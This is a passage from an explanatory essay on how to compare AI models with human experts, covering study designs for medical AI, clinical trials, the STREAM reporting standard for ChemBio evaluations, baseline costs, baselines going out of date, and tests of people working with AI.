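Such openness is rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results for AI models and found that 96.5% of combinations of model, test and score lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results, so outsiders usually had no second result to check a score against.

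### Matching the sentence to the design

Each sentence in this table assumes that the result favored the program by more than chance would explain.

| Design | Strongest sentence it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A few physicians and the program answer the same convenient set of cases | "It scored higher than these physicians on these cases." | Whether other physicians or cases would give the same result |
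| A few physicians answer cases sampled from a defined group of patients | "It is more accurate than these physicians on the files of such patients." | How typical the physicians are |
| Many physicians, sampled from their profession, answer sampled cases | "It is more accurate than the average emergency physician on the files of such patients." | How physicians do with the patient in front of them |
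| The program reads each new patient's file while physicians work as usual without seeing its answers | "Its diagnoses are more accurate than those physicians make in ordinary practice at these hospitals." | Whether physicians would follow its advice |
| Physicians diagnose test cases, with the program's help on a random half | "It helps physicians diagnose such cases." | Whether it helps on a busy shift |
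| A trial in practice gives the program to randomly chosen clinicians, and experts judge their decisions | "It improves clinicians' decisions." | Whether patients do better |
| A trial in practice gives the program to randomly chosen clinicians and follows their patients | "It improves patients' outcomes." | Whether it would do so elsewhere |

A claim in a lower row doesn't imply the claims above it. A program can help physicians without being more accurate than they are, for instance by catching the mistakes they make when tired.

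A trial in Kenya shows why the last two rows need separate evidence. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave an AI assistant to about half of 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) at 16 clinics. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis in the notes were 1.74 times as high with the assistant, and treatment plans improved by a similar amount. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore supports the claim that the assistant improved recorded decisions, but leaves open whether patients benefited. Simulations suggested that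 detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Flaws that block a claim and flaws that narrow it

A flaw should block the claim if it could have produced the AI's lead by itself. If the lead is real but applies to different people, cases or conditions than the claim mentions, the claim only needs to be narrowed. Tools for judging diagnostic studies make a similar distinction. QUADAS-3 assesses bias and applicability separately, according to the University of Bristol. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* notes that QUADAS-C covers only bias.

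These flaws should normally block a claim:

- The two sides answered different cases, and nobody assigned the cases at random. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) gives the example of comparing a model's score on curated images with clinicians' performance in routine practice.
- The program had seen the answers in training, or can find them without the evidence it is supposed to interpret.
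- One side helped to decide which answers count as correct.
- The researchers changed the program, dropped readers or chose the score after seeing results.
- Only one side's wrong answers got a second look.

Researchers can sometimes defend the claim by showing that the flaw is too small to matter. In Microsoft's preprint, for example, the AI grader made too few mistakes to explain a 64-point lead. A similar flaw would matter far more in the invented study, where the lead is six points.

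Using generalists instead of specialists, banning reference books, choosing only hard cases, working with a single hospital or giving physicians only text narrows the claim a study can support. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* goes too far in calling the conclusions of text-only studies "scientifically invalid" and comparing them to declaring that calculators have replaced mathematicians. If a program diagnoses patients from written files better than physicians do, the result is valid for written files, and doctors do sometimes have to judge a patient from a file. The conclusion becomes invalid when it is stated without that limit.

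### What STREAM requires of a human baseline

AI companies also compare their models with experts to judge whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which researchers drew up with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, companies and civil society, sets out what a company should report about such tests. It has a minimum and a full-credit level for each item:

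| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number, field of expertise, and education or experience | How researchers recruited them, and any likely bias, such as taking everyone from one research group |
| Scores | A suitable summary of human performance | The uncertainty, the reason for the summary, and any differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How researchers motivated participants, and how long a typical question took |
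| No human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the score | Details supporting both |

The company must include this information in its own report even if another organization tested the people. A company may acceptably have no baseline because of high cost, legal limits, or safety risks, or because weaker models have already far surpassed experts on the task. Without one, it could ask a panel of experts which scores would be worrying, but it would have no measured human score to support a claim that the model beats experts.

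The standard covers reporting, so a company could get full credit for perfectly describing a poor baseline. Reporting still matters, because missing details can change how a result looks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) helped write the standard and applied it to three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three.

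In one of those comparisons, on a virology test, the experts had to select every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one correct option, which is easier. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch. The harder format can lower scores considerably. Two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, both scored 59% on the easier version but 35% and 44% on the harder one. None of the three reports stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusions, whereas the decision rule in the invented study does.

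In this field, a baseline that underestimates experts makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and one that overestimates them could make a dangerous model look safe.

### Educated adults instead of experts

To measure progress toward artificial general intelligence, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing AI systems on ten broad abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social understanding. The baseline would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each ability, researchers would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

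A sample of educated adults can show how an AI system's general abilities compare with theirs, a question for which a sample of experts would be far too narrow. But the broader sample can't show that AI beats experts. Agweyu and colleagues cite an average of 3.9 physicians per 1,000 people in the richer countries of the OECD, so a sample of 1,000 educated adults might include five or six physicians. If everyone in the sample took the breathlessness test, a program at the 99th percentile would have outscored 990 people and could still have scored below every physician.

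Burnell and colleagues write that tests of general abilities are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

### The cost of a good baseline

The comparison costs $125,500, although the program can answer all 600 cases in a day. The physicians account for only about a third of that cost. The other $82,000 pays for deciding the correct answers, grading and review, most of which a trustworthy test of the program would need even if no physician took part.

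Later studies can also share much of the cost. To test another program, researchers would need to grade only its 600 answers and review the new disputes, as long as the cases have stayed private. Other baselines can cost less. *STREAM* includes an invented example in which 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, for at most $24,000 before bonuses. *ABC-Bench* paid its biologists $200 for each finished task, but someone who used all five hours allowed would have earned only $40 an hour. Low pay may discourage good experts or careful work.

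The best reply is that the size of the baseline should depend on the claim. Five physicians who each diagnose the same 40 patients would need 20 hours and cost $3,000. The standard error of the lead would be

√(10² / 5 + 45² / 40) ≈ 8.4 points,

so the interval would extend at least 16 points each way. That is useless for confirming a six-point lead but ample for one of 64 points. A small baseline is also enough if the claim covers only the people who took part, or if the result will only decide whether to pay for a larger study. The researchers must still describe it honestly, with the number of people, the interval and the conditions next to the score. A hospital that plans to replace staff needs stronger evidence.

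### Baselines that go out of date

By the time a study appears, the company may have released a better model, and the experts may have started using AI themselves. Models can also pass a baseline, which then no longer shows which of two leading models is better. In April 2026, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on three tests of biology knowledge run by SecureBio, an organization that evaluates AI models. On a fourth, the only expert it did not outscore had answered just two questions.

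They still show that the models passed those experts, and when they did so. *STREAM* recommends human scores partly because they change more slowly than the scores of the latest models. If companies compare each new model only with the previous one, every step may look small while the models' abilities reach a dangerous level.

A new model requires a new AI score but not necessarily a new human one. Physicians' ability to diagnose from a file without AI probably changes little in a year, but their usual way of working may change a lot. A claim about unaided physicians therefore stays valid longer than one about ordinary practice. Researchers should date the claim and decide beforehand what will trigger a new study, as *EnterpriseVal* recommends. In the invented study, a new version of the program would trigger a rerun of the AI test, and a survey showing that a fifth of emergency physicians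 use AI for diagnosis would trigger new human tests with AI allowed.

### Testing people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to testing AI against people. They argue that such tests encourage developers to build replacements for workers and rarely reward a system for asking good questions or admitting uncertainty. They want researchers to instead measure how much more people achieve with AI. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, in a separate paper also called *Position*, make a similar case for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. According to *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, the relevant comparison in medicine is usually between clinicians who use AI and clinicians who don't.

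There is good evidence that an AI system's own score can't replace such a test. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, often because people left out symptoms, and people then failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions. These models are now old and newer ones may ask better questions, but only another test with people could show whether the problem has gone, because simulated users did better than real ones in the same study.

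Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone, which they say measure something different. They propose using these tests for quick screening, then testing with simulated users, and finally testing systems close to release with real people.

Tests of people working with AI also need a baseline of people working without it. Bean and colleagues had a control group who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants using AI. Without this group, the study could not have shown that people using AI did worse than they might have without it.

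The AI's score when working alone also matters. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Without the model's own score, the study would have found a small benefit and missed how much good advice the physicians had ignored. If the 40 physicians in the invented study returned to diagnose new patients, half of them with the program's help, the researchers should report scores for physicians alone, physicians with the program, and the program alone.
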